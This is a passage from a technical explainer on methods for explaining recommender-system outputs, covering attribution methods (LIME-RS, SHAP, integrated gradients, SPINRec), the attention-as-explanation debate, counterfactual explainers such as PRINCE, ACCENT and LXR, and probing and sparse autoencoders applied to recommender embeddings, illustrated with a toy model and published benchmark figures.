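| MovieLens | 0.151 | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| Yahoo | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.153 |

SHAP did better than LIME-RS only on the Amazon data, where users have about five interactions on average. This may be because a sample can cover most subsets of such a short history. All these results are averages, and scores for individual users vary widely. The ranking of methods also depends on the recommender. LIME-RS was clearly the best method tested on a diffusion model, which recommends items by gradually removing noise from a user's history, though the researchers report this comparison only for the Amazon data.

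LIME-RS took less than 0.03 seconds per item on every dataset, while SHAP took 0.7 seconds on MovieLens and 1.3 on Yahoo. The theoretical guarantees behind Shapley values evidently didn't make up for how hard they are to estimate on longer histories.

### Integrated gradients

An engineer with access to a model's parameters can use gradients instead of deleting whole films. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the toy user, the gradients are 1 for A and 2 each for B and C, which match the effects of deleting each film alone.

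Gradients at a single point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero at an input of 2, so the input would get no credit even though it entirely determined the output.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

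IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5 percent of it. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a user can check whether there were enough steps.

The baseline for the toy example is an empty history. Along the path from there to the full history, every film has the same value, α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for A is always 1, so A gets a credit of 1. The gradient for B is 2·C, which equals 2α and integrates to 1, so B also gets 1. C gets 1 by the same calculation.

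These attributions match the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and the Shapley method can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it equally. The researchers concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

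Integrated gradients has a further problem when inputs can only be 0 or 1. Halfway along the path, the user has watched half of each film, which never happens in the data. Suppose a second version of the toy model computes 2·B²·C instead of 2·B·C. The two versions agree on all eight real histories, but from an empty baseline the second gives B a credit of 4/3 and C only 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore depends partly on how the model treats impossible histories, whereas the Shapley values computed from real histories are 1 each for B and C in both versions.

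Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method, integrated gradients, is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable conditions. Later researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. None of these results establishes which baseline an engineer should use.

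### Why SPINRec uses other people's histories

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal, such as a black picture. The equivalent for a recommender seems to be an empty history. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* that this baseline works poorly because a film the user hasn't watched is 0 at both ends of the path, so it can never get any credit. Recommenders, however, also use the fact that a user hasn't watched a film.

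An empty baseline gives no credit to the absence of a film that would have lowered the score. In the three-film EASE example with a negative weight, having watched film 1 added 0.656 to film 2's score, and having watched film 3 subtracted 0.094. For a user who has watched only film 1, an empty baseline gives film 1 all the credit. If the baseline is a user who has watched only film 3, film 1 still gets 0.656, but the absence of film 3 also gets 0.094.

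Another problem with using a real person's history as the baseline is that the attribution depends on which person is chosen. Suppose the baseline in the toy example is someone who has watched B and C. Only A differs between the two histories, so the attribution is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. This correctly explains why T scores higher for our user than for that person, but it is a poor explanation of why T beat the rival, since A made no difference to that. If the baseline is instead someone who has watched only A, the attribution is 0 for A and 1 each for B and C, the two films that did affect whether T beat the rival.

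Barkan and colleagues' method, SPINRec, therefore tries several baselines and keeps the best result:

1. Draw a number of real users' histories at random.
2. Calculate integrated gradients from each one to the history of the user in question.
3. Test each attribution by altering the user's history according to its ranking and measuring how the recommendation responds.
4. Keep the attribution that does best on the test.

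In the toy example, the first baseline ranks A highest, but T is still recommended after A is deleted. The second ranks B and C highest, and T is no longer recommended if either is deleted, so SPINRec would keep the second attribution. Barkan and colleagues found that sampling more than about ten baselines brought little further benefit. SPINRec outperformed the other methods in their benchmarks, but it selects its explanations with the same kind of test the benchmarks use.

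The cost is proportional to

κ · Q · (J + N·|V|)

where κ is the number of baselines, Q the number of parameters, J the number of gradient steps, N the number of altered histories in each test, and |V| the number of items in the catalogue. This grows much more slowly than exact Shapley values do. But N·|V| is usually far larger than J, so most of the work goes into testing the attributions, and it would be expensive for a catalogue of millions of items.

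Barkan and colleagues call SPINRec model-agnostic because it works with different kinds of recommender, but it needs gradients, which an outside auditor usually can't get from a platform. Because it chooses baselines at random, it could also give different explanations on different runs, as LIME-RS did. Users who see the resulting numbers would not know whose history theirs was being compared with unless the platform supplied that information.

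### One recommendation, many attributions

The toy has now produced quite a few answers for a single user and a single recommendation:

| Method and comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all histories equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, nearby histories favoured | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| LIME, explaining whether T wins | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, missing means not watched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, missing means average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
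| Integrated gradients from an empty history | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from a viewer of B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a viewer of A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ because they use different outputs or comparisons, not because of arithmetic errors. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which output and comparison it uses.

No row shows that B and C work only as a pair. Any method that gives each film one number leaves this out, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not handle interactions between inputs. Some methods do estimate interactions, including GLIDER, which Anelli and colleagues mention. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the history's length, and a list of pairs is harder to show a user than a list of films.

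### Reading attention weights as credit

In a recommender built on attention, an attention layer gives each item in the user's history a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Because the weights resemble shares of credit, such a recommender may seem to need none of the methods above.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on language models. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text in order and mix information from neighbouring words before the attention layer weighs them. If the weights show which words mattered, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. On a set of film reviews, the correlation between the attention ranking and a gradient-based ranking was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with a ranking based on the effect of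 deleting each word was about 0.3. On a set of newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights after training, without changing the rest of the network. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", while an altered set emphasized "was" and produced the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting the words with the most attention can mislead people about what determined the output.

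Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from altered weights. The component that produces the weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had used an automated search to find new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so the existence of others does not refute it.

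They then proposed their own tests, the simplest of which trains the network with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this was almost as accurate as learned attention, scoring 0.960 against 0.964 on one and 0.934 against 0.942 on the other. Shuffling the attention weights on these datasets therefore proves little, because the network didn't need learned attention.

Another test put the original model's attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. When predicting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original model's weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter.

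Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found by searching, and the simpler network usually performed worse with them than with the originals. Its score on the film reviews fell from 0.905 to 0.700, but on a task about anaemia it did just as well with the substitute weights.

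The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights are not arbitrary, but the weights can carry useful information about a word without measuring how much it affected this model's output. Neither side disputes that attention weights correlate only weakly with the effect of deleting an input, and that result is more relevant to someone who wants to know what would happen without the input.

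The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied a different question, whether attention helps people trust and rely on a model appropriately. They concluded that it does not, even on tasks where attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance.

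None of these experiments involved recommenders, but they suggest that the network's design matters. Jain and Wallace found a correlation of about 0.65 on the film reviews in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer combined them. A recommender with a single attention layer over separate item embeddings resembles that network. SASRec is closer to the recurrent networks, because after its first block each position already contains a mixture of items. A large weight on the third position in the second block is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the third film. The shortcuts past each layer also carry information that the weights don't show, and Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to interpreting attention in recurrent networks.

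However the dispute turns out, SASRec's attention weights also can't explain why T ranked above the rival. The model computes the user's embedding before comparing it with any candidate, so the weights are the same for every film it might recommend.

Even with a single layer, the weight is only part of a film's contribution. If the user's embedding is the weighted sum of the value lists vᵢ, with attention weights aᵢ, and t is film T's embedding, then

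score of T = Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · t)

A film with 80 percent of the attention and a dot product of 0.5 contributes 0.4 to T's score, while one with 20 percent of the attention and a dot product of 4 contributes 0.8. If a film's dot product is negative, more attention to it lowers T's score. An engineer can calculate the exact contributions in this simple design, so there is no reason to display the attention weights instead.

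For deeper recommenders, a sensible place to start is Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, which replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the model recommends about as well with equal weights, the learned weights are not worth showing to anyone. If it does much worse, the model relies on attention, but an engineer still has to delete the highlighted films from the user's history to find out whether a particular recommendation depended on them.

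## Finding what would have changed the recommendation

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a user's history that would have removed an item from the recommendations. Most methods only look for items to delete from the history, so a typical explanation is "we would not have recommended this film if you had not watched that one". Anyone who can run the model can check this by deleting the watched film from the history and looking at the new list.

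In the toy recommender, film T scores A + 2·B·C, or 3 for a user who has watched all three films, and its rival scores 1.5. Deleting B or C alone lowers T's score to 1, so the rival is recommended instead. Deleting A alone lowers it to 2, so T is still recommended. The smallest counterfactuals are therefore deleting B alone and deleting C alone, although Shapley values and integrated gradients from an empty history gave each of the three films a credit of 1.

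Both answers are right, because the attribution explains T's 3 points and the counterfactual explains its lead of 1.5, which losing A's single point does not use up. If the rival's score changes, the counterfactuals change too, but the attribution of T's score stays the same:

| Rival's score | Smallest deletions that make T lose | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A and B together, or A and C together | 1, 1, 1 |
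| 1.5 | B, or C | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2.5 | A, or B, or C | 1, 1, 1 |

When the rival scores 0.5, either A alone or B and C together is enough for T to win, so deleting any one film doesn't change the recommendation. Someone who deleted one film at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Trying every possible set of deletions is impractical for a real history, since 95 films have about 78 trillion sets of eleven alone.

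### PRINCE: random walks on a graph

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) introduced a shortcut for recommenders that store users, items, reviews and categories as points in a graph and score items with a random walk. The walk starts at the user. At each step, it jumps back to the user with probability 0.15 and otherwise follows a link to a neighbouring point. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends at that item.

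Deleting one of the user's actions, such as a rating, removes a link and changes every item's score. It might seem that each set of deletions would need a new calculation, but Ghazimatin and colleagues proved otherwise. After any deletion, an item's score is a sum with one term for each remaining action, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all items. That factor can't affect which of two items ranks higher. The recommended item r therefore beats a replacement r* as long as this sum over the remaining actions is positive:

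Σ W(n) · [S(n, r) − S(n, r*)]

W(n) is the probability of leaving the user by the link to point n, and S(n, r) is the score of r for a walk that starts at n, calculated with all the user's actions deleted. No term depends on which other actions remain, so deleting the largest terms first gives the smallest possible set. In the paper's worked example, the user has two actions, with terms of 0.095 and −0.022, which sum to 0.073, so r ranks first. Deleting the first action leaves −0.022, so r* ranks first instead.

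PRINCE does this for each permitted replacement and returns the smallest set it finds. Permitting more replacements can make that set smaller. On Amazon data, its average size fell from 5.09 actions when the replacement had to come from the original top three to 1.80 when it could come from the top twenty.

A short explanation can still be odd. One shopper's recommendation of a baby stroller depended on a high rating for a nursery storage unit. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a Google Chromecast, a video-streaming device. Still, people seem to like explanations based on the user's own actions. Ghazimatin and colleagues showed 500 crowd workers explanations of this kind and others based on connections through other people, and 70 percent found the first kind more useful.

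The same sorting method would work for EASE, whose scores also have one term for each film. It does not work for the toy recommender or for deep models in general, because film B's contribution can depend on whether the user has also watched film C.

### ACCENT: influence functions

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, extended the approach to deep models. Their method, ACCENT, uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would have differed if one training example had been missing. The estimate avoids retraining the model:

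new θ − θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and n for the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how the error on the removed example z changes with the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average error over all examples curves around θ. If the error curves sharply, the other examples tightly constrain the parameters, so removing z changes them little.

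Suppose the model is one number, chosen to minimize half the squared distance to the ratings 1, 2 and 6. The best choice is their average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the rating of 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing this rating would change the model by −1, from 3 to 2. The true answer is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate gets more accurate with more ratings, because each one has less effect on the average.

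ACCENT uses these estimates to calculate how much each film in the history contributes to the gap between the recommended item and a possible replacement. It then selects films in order of contribution until their total exceeds the gap. For one user, the result was that without *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather* in the history, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather II*.

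Adding up the effects of separate deletions can overestimate their combined effect. If the rival in the toy example scores 0.5, T leads by 2.5. Deleting B alone lowers T's score by 2 points, and so does deleting C alone. These effects add up to 4, more than enough to put the rival ahead, but deleting both lowers the score by only 2, because that is all B and C contributed together. T still wins with the point from A. Tran and colleagues found that ACCENT sometimes overestimates the effect of a set in this way and stops searching too soon. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that this way of searching may give smaller explanations that are more often wrong.

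Tran and colleagues tested ACCENT on 452 MovieLens users by retraining the models without the films in its explanations. The predicted replacement became the top recommendation in about 57 percent of cases for neural collaborative filtering and 82 percent for a second model, which uses attention. Explanations for the second model used 2.8 films each. Selecting films for that model by attention weight alone worked in 73 percent of cases and took 9.4 films, which is further evidence against treating attention weights as a measure of how much each film contributed to the recommendation.

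### Changing the input or retraining the model

In the toy example, the history changed but the formula stayed the same, whereas retraining can change the model itself. An engineer can run the existing model once to see what it would recommend for a history without film B. To find out what it would recommend if the company had trained it without that record, the engineer has to retrain it or use an estimate such as ACCENT's.

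Some recommenders, such as neural collaborative filtering, store an embedding for each user and do not use the history when they score a film, so deleting a film from the history changes nothing until someone retrains the model. EASE, SASRec and the variational autoencoder take the history as input, so the effect of deleting a film can be measured with or without retraining. The two results will probably be close on a platform with millions of users, since one record hardly affects the shared parameters.

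A user who clears a film from their history and wants to know what they will see tonight needs the answer for the existing model. Neither answer describes what would have happened if the user had never watched B, since they might not have watched C either, particularly if the recommender suggested C because of B.

### LXR: a network trained to select films

PRINCE and ACCENT start a new search for each recommendation. In *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Barkan, Bogina and colleagues instead train a second network, LXR, to estimate which films a recommendation depends on. LXR works with any recommender that supplies gradients.

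The network takes a history and a recommended item and produces a mask, which gives each film in the history a number between 0 and 1. During training, the recommender's own parameters stay fixed. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, build on LXR and train their masks with terms that, in simplified form, minimize

−log s(x·m) + log s(x·(1 − m)) + λ·Σm

Here x is the history, m is the mask and s is the recommender's score for the item. The first term is small when the films with high mask values are enough to keep the item's score high. The second is small when the score falls sharply without those films. The third penalizes large masks, so only a few films get high values.

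The network takes a lot of computation to train, but it then produces explanations very quickly. Nguyen and colleagues measured about 0.002 seconds per explanation on MovieLens, compared with 0.3 seconds for both PRINCE and ACCENT. To turn the mask into a counterfactual explanation, someone still has to choose the value above which a film counts as one to delete.

### How often the methods succeed

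The original papers tested their methods on different data and defined success differently. Nguyen and colleagues therefore rebuilt eleven methods and compared them on six recommenders and three datasets. They presented the study in July 2026 at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference. They kept each recommender's parameters fixed and counted an explanation as successful if making the changes it named pushed the item out of the top of the list. The table shows the results for matrix factorization, with the top of the list defined as the first three places.

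| Dataset | Method | Success rate | Average deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fashion | PRINCE | 21% | 0.4 |
| | ACCENT | 26% | 0.5 |
| | LXR | 74% | 1.8 |
| MovieLens | PRINCE | 14% | 10.3 |
| | ACCENT | 18% | 1.0 |
| | LXR | 81% | 11.2 |
| Yahoo | PRINCE | 17% | 4.0 |
| | ACCENT | 27% | 0.9 |
| | LXR | 71% | 2.5 |

LXR succeeded far more often than the others, but its explanations were not the smallest possible. In this test, it deleted every film with a mask value above 0.5 without checking whether deleting fewer would be enough. A MovieLens user would get a list of about eleven films and could not tell which deletions were needed to change the recommendation. A platform could shorten the list by putting the films back one at a time and deleting again only those whose return restored the recommendation.

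The results probably understate ACCENT's performance. Its inventors designed it to replace the top-ranked item, so they counted a drop to second place as a success, while this test counts it as a failure. The averages and standard deviations also match those of a method that deletes at most one film, whereas ACCENT deleted about three to five on average in its inventors' tests. Its 18 percent on MovieLens therefore mostly shows that deleting one film is rarely enough. PRINCE was also at a disadvantage because its proof applies only to recommenders that use random walks.

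The benchmark also included methods for graph recommenders such as LightGCN, where a user's recommendations depend on other users' histories. On MovieLens, C2Explainer removed the item from the top three in 98 percent of cases, but it changed about 222,000 interactions on average. When it could only delete interactions, not add them, it succeeded in 89 percent of cases with about 9,800 deletions. Another method, CF², changed about 62,000 interactions and succeeded in only 55 percent of cases. The dataset has 575,128 interactions, so CF² changed more than a tenth of them to explain one recommendation, nearly all of them in other users' histories.

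Other graph methods made small changes and usually failed. UNR-Explainer changed about one interaction and succeeded 19 percent of the time. GREASE, which was designed for recommenders, succeeded in 85 percent of cases on the small Amazon dataset but only 19 percent on MovieLens. On the Yahoo data, CF² took almost 16 minutes per explanation, and three of the six graph methods ran out of memory.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the difference in size to the direction of the search. CF² and C2Explainer start with a large set of changes and shrink it, while UNR-Explainer starts with a small set and adds to it. Starting small seems better for explanations that users are meant to read, even if the search more often finds nothing.

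### Why this item and not that one

PRINCE and ACCENT select the replacement item, usually whichever gives the shortest explanation. But a user may ask why the system ranked a particular item lower. To answer that, Varasteh and colleagues look for films whose removal would reverse the order of two given items.

Their simplest method runs LXR on both items and gives each film in the history the value

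(mask value for the higher item) × (1 − mask value for the lower item)

For example, a film with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because deleting it would lower both items' scores. A film with values of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is the better one to delete. Their best method keeps this formula but trains the network specifically for comparisons.

In the tests, the higher item was the user's top recommendation and the lower one came from places two to ten. With a variational autoencoder on MovieLens, the best method reversed the order for 92 percent of users, deleting 21 films on average. ACCENT reversed it for 77 percent, deleting 34 films on average, though it did better than the new method on one of the six combinations of data and recommender. These explanations are too long to show users, but the test probably exaggerates their length. It deleted a tenth of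 the history at a time, which is nine or ten films for an average MovieLens user, so it could not have found a set of two or three.

Varasteh and colleagues also give a shorter example with a made-up user. *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart* because of *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*, and removing those three reversed the order. *Apollo 13* and *War of the Worlds*, which are also science fiction, had much lower values. Someone guessing from genre alone would not have known which films mattered.

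Some recommendations may be impossible to reverse by changing the user's history. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic change would lead a mainstream recommender to rank *A Taste of Cherry*, an acclaimed Iranian film, above *Barbie*. In that case, the honest explanation is that *Barbie* is popular. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, similarly allow their method to report no explanation, for example when a system recommends the most popular items regardless of history.

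Popular films in the user's history cause a different problem. "If you had not watched *Star Wars* and *Titanic*" may be accurate, but someone who had watched neither would be quite unusual, and the user has to imagine being that person. When Varasteh and colleagues barred the most popular 15 percent of items from explanations, the share of users whose recommendations they could explain fell from 81 to 56 percent for matrix factorization on MovieLens, and from 87 to 24 percent on Yahoo. They have not yet tested these explanations on people.

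Other methods change the product instead of the user's history. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) looks for the smallest change to an item's features that would stop the system from recommending it. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) extends this to comparisons between any two items. These methods would be more useful to a seller, who can improve a phone's battery but can't change what customers have bought.

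### Unrealistic histories

Few real people have a history that includes the third film of a trilogy but not the second. The recommender may behave strangely when the second film is deleted to create such a history, so a counterfactual can be true of the model and still depend on a case that almost never occurs.

Xu and colleagues generate more realistic histories with a variational autoencoder, which learns what real histories look like and then replaces some of the user's items to produce similar histories. They run the recommender on these histories and estimate which past items its output depends on.

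Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, consider only deletions or lower ratings, but take into account how likely the edited history is under a statistical model of the training data. For instance, someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars might easily have given it three, but probably not one. They call this likelihood "plausibility", though it describes the edited history, not how convincing the explanation seems.

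They applied their method to EASE, whose scores are simple enough for an exact solver, which can usually prove that no better answer exists. Requiring the edited history to be realistic made the explanations longer. On Amazon book data, the solver had to delete 1.1 items on average without this requirement, and 2.6 when the edited history had to be at least as likely as the median real one.

They also tried a shortcut that only required the item's score to fall below that of the last item on the original list. About 30 percent of the resulting explanations were false, because the deletions had also lowered other items' scores, so the item stayed on the list.

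Černý and colleagues then tested five versions on 20 people, using the participants' own bank transactions to recommend shops that offered cashback. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much sense each explanation made, and every version averaged above 4. The highest-rated version had no model of realism and used the shortcut. It scored significantly higher than three of the other four versions, perhaps because it named the fewest shops, about three on average. Participants said they preferred shorter explanations.

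This is a small study, but it gives little reason to think users value realistic histories enough to accept longer explanations. If the shortcut failed as often here as it did on the public data, some of the explanations people rated most highly were wrong.

### More than one right answer

In the toy example, "because you watched B" and "because you watched C" are equally good counterfactuals, but PRINCE returns only one. Ghazimatin and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several smallest sets but do not consider this a concern. One explanation is enough for a user who wants to get rid of film T, but a user who wants to know what the system relied on could conclude from "because you watched B" that C played no part.

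The platform also has some discretion over which explanation to give. If deleting either a cookery video or a video about depression from the user's history would have removed a recommendation, the platform could truthfully mention only the cookery video. An auditor would want to see both. An engineer with an exact solver can find the alternatives by ruling out each answer and searching again. Černý and colleagues' solver took a median of 11 seconds per search, which is too slow for explaining every item on a page but probably acceptable when someone asks about one.

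## Reading the model's internal representations

Attributions and counterfactual explanations describe a recommendation in terms of the films in one user's history, but some questions are about the whole model. An auditor may want to know whether a job recommender distinguishes men from women, and a music service may want to know whether its model has learned genres or mostly recommends whatever is popular. Thousands of explanations of single recommendations might hint at an answer, but each would only list items. A more direct approach is to study the numbers the model computes as it turns a history into a score.

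This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner computations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe internal values from methods that change them. Changing a value is the surest way to find out whether the output depends on it.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. An analyst might, for example, train one to predict users' age brackets from their embeddings. If the probe does better than chance on new users, the embeddings contain information about age.

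*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) reports how well a probe could predict which of seven age brackets a user belonged to from the user's embedding. The probe was right for up to 44.9 percent of users, compared with 34.7 percent for always guessing the most common bracket, and larger embeddings gave better predictions. *EXTRACT* (2023) describes a similar test for gender, age and occupation on MovieLens embeddings that the recommender had learned without any of that information. People of different ages tend to watch different films, so a model that learns viewing patterns also learns something about age.

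A successful probe does not show that the recommender uses the information. Suppose the toy recommender computes three numbers, A, 2·B·C and D, but adds only the first two to get film T's score. D is 1 if the user has watched a fourth film. A probe would recover D perfectly, although D has no effect on the score. The probe could succeed even if the model never computed D, as long as the users who had watched the fourth film were the same ones who had watched both B and C.

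Results from large probes are harder to interpret than results from small ones. *UP5* (2023) describes a seven-layer network that probes a recommender built on a language model. A network of that size may be able to infer a user's age from viewing habits recorded in the embedding, so its success is weaker evidence that the recommender had already inferred the user's age.

Van Marken and Petcu (2025) make the general point in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* that probing reveals correlations, not causes. A probe also finds only what the analyst thought to look for.

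### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an embedding using a few active features from a large set. It learns these features during training, so nobody has to specify them beforehand. Each feature is a direction in the embedding space and can combine many coordinates.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, use the standard form:

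h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

Here x is the embedding, h is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstructed embedding. Each column of W′ is the direction that one feature adds. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

For example, take an embedding with two coordinates and an autoencoder with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A user at (0.6, 0.8) can be written as 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, or as 1 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the activations add up to 1.4 in the first and 1 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the third direction. The penalty also shrinks activations a little, so with λ at 0.1, the best activation here is 0.95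 instead of 1. Some autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

### RecSAE and its names

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to four recommenders, including a matrix factorization, LightGCN and SASRec, using data on groceries, films, music and local businesses. Each model represents a user with 64 numbers just before it scores items. Their autoencoder, RecSAE, turned these numbers into 1,024 features, only eight of which could be active at once.

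They named and checked each feature as follows:

1. Find the ten cases in which the feature is most active. A case is a user's history and the model's top recommendation.
2. Give five of them to a language model, Llama-3-8B, which writes a one-sentence description.
3. Have the language model use this description to predict the feature's activation in the other five cases and in five where the feature is inactive.
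4. Record the share of these ten predictions that are right about whether the feature is strongly active.

A name passed if it scored at least 0.8. Between 63 and 227 names passed for each combination of model and dataset, or about 9 to 23 percent of the total. Some probably passed by luck. Tossing a coin for each prediction would give eight or more right answers for about 55 names in every 1,000. The number that passed by luck is probably lower than that, because according to the instructions most activations are zero, and always predicting zero would score exactly 0.5.

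Wang and colleagues named the 64 original coordinates in the same way, and between 1 and 11 of those names passed. Much of this difference comes from the number of candidates. Across all sixteen combinations, about 14 percent of the features' names passed, compared with 8 percent of the coordinates' names. For SASRec on groceries, both rates were about 16 percent.

Three experts then rated how well 100 of the names described the items that activated the feature, and the average was 3.89 out of 4. But these names had all scored above 0.8, so the average doesn't cover the majority that failed. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately more than chance would predict. Their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they judged only whether a name fitted a list of items.

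Many of the published examples are convincing. SASRec had features for *Star Trek* films, Beatles songs and gluten-free baking mixes, although it had learned only from item identifiers. The examples from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, are less convincing. One feature was active for a Mexican restaurant, a hot-chicken restaurant and an American restaurant, all in Nashville. Llama described it as Southern-style places that serve traditional American comfort food. Another feature was labelled French-inspired fine dining, but its three examples were all in Philadelphia and one was listed under beer gardens. These features may represent cities, so someone who trusted the names could conclude that the model had learned about cuisine when it may mostly have learned where people live.

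### Checking features against known facts

A safer way to check a feature is to compare it with facts about the items. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained GPTRec, a transformer similar to SASRec, on MovieLens and looked for the feature that correlated best with each genre. The correlation was 0.71 for horror and 0.64 for science fiction, but only 0.29 for crime. The average was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best original coordinates. The horror feature was active for nearly nine in ten horror films, but the crime feature was active for only about a third of crime films, so an inactive crime feature is little evidence that a film isn't about crime.

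Probes trained to recognize each genre had an average correlation of 0.7. An analyst who already knows what to look for is probably better off with a probe. The autoencoder is more useful for finding things nobody thought to test, such as features for Japanese animation and the *Star Wars* series.

Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, address a problem with the usual loss function. A small error in an embedding can change the order of the recommendations, so a close reconstruction may still give the wrong list. They therefore run the reconstructed embeddings through the recommender, whose parameters stay fixed, and minimize

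α·‖x − x̂‖² + β·(average of (ŷ − ỹ)²)

together with penalties that keep the features sparse. Here ŷ is the original score for a user and an item, and ỹ is the score from their reconstructed embeddings. The average is over a random sample of pairs.

The researchers tested matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens and on music data from Last.fm. GPT-4.5 named the features. To check each name, the researchers used the datasets' genre labels to measure what share of the items that most activated the feature matched its name. The table gives this share for the top 50 films.

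| Feature | Matrix factorization | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Drama | 98% | 65% |
| Action | 60% | none found |
| Animation | 48% | 76% |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Dramas made up 47 percent of viewings in Klenitskiy and colleagues' larger MovieLens dataset, so a feature unrelated to drama might still have many dramas among its top films.

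Arviv and colleagues also found a feature for popularity in each model. In neural collaborative filtering, the ten films that activated it most strongly were on average in the top 1 percent of the catalogue by popularity. This is an advantage over attributions to a user's history, which cannot show that a film ranked highly because it is popular with everyone.

Without the prediction term, recommendations from the reconstructed embeddings agreed poorly with the original recommendations. Increasing the term's weight, β, improved agreement with diminishing returns, but made the features less sparse. The top items for each feature were most similar, by the researchers' measure, at intermediate values of β. The researchers tuned their autoencoders to maximize this similarity, so they selected the version that was easiest to interpret rather than the most faithful one.

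### Raising and lowering a feature

To test whether a feature matters, an analyst can change its activation, convert the features back into an embedding and run the rest of the recommender. If changing a science fiction feature puts more science fiction in the list, the recommender responds to that feature's direction in the embedding.

Klenitskiy and colleagues changed the science fiction feature for a user whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting it to 2 added several science fiction films to the list, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. For most of the features they tested, accuracy fell by less than 10 percent as long as the setting stayed between −2 and 2. Directions found with probes worked about as well.

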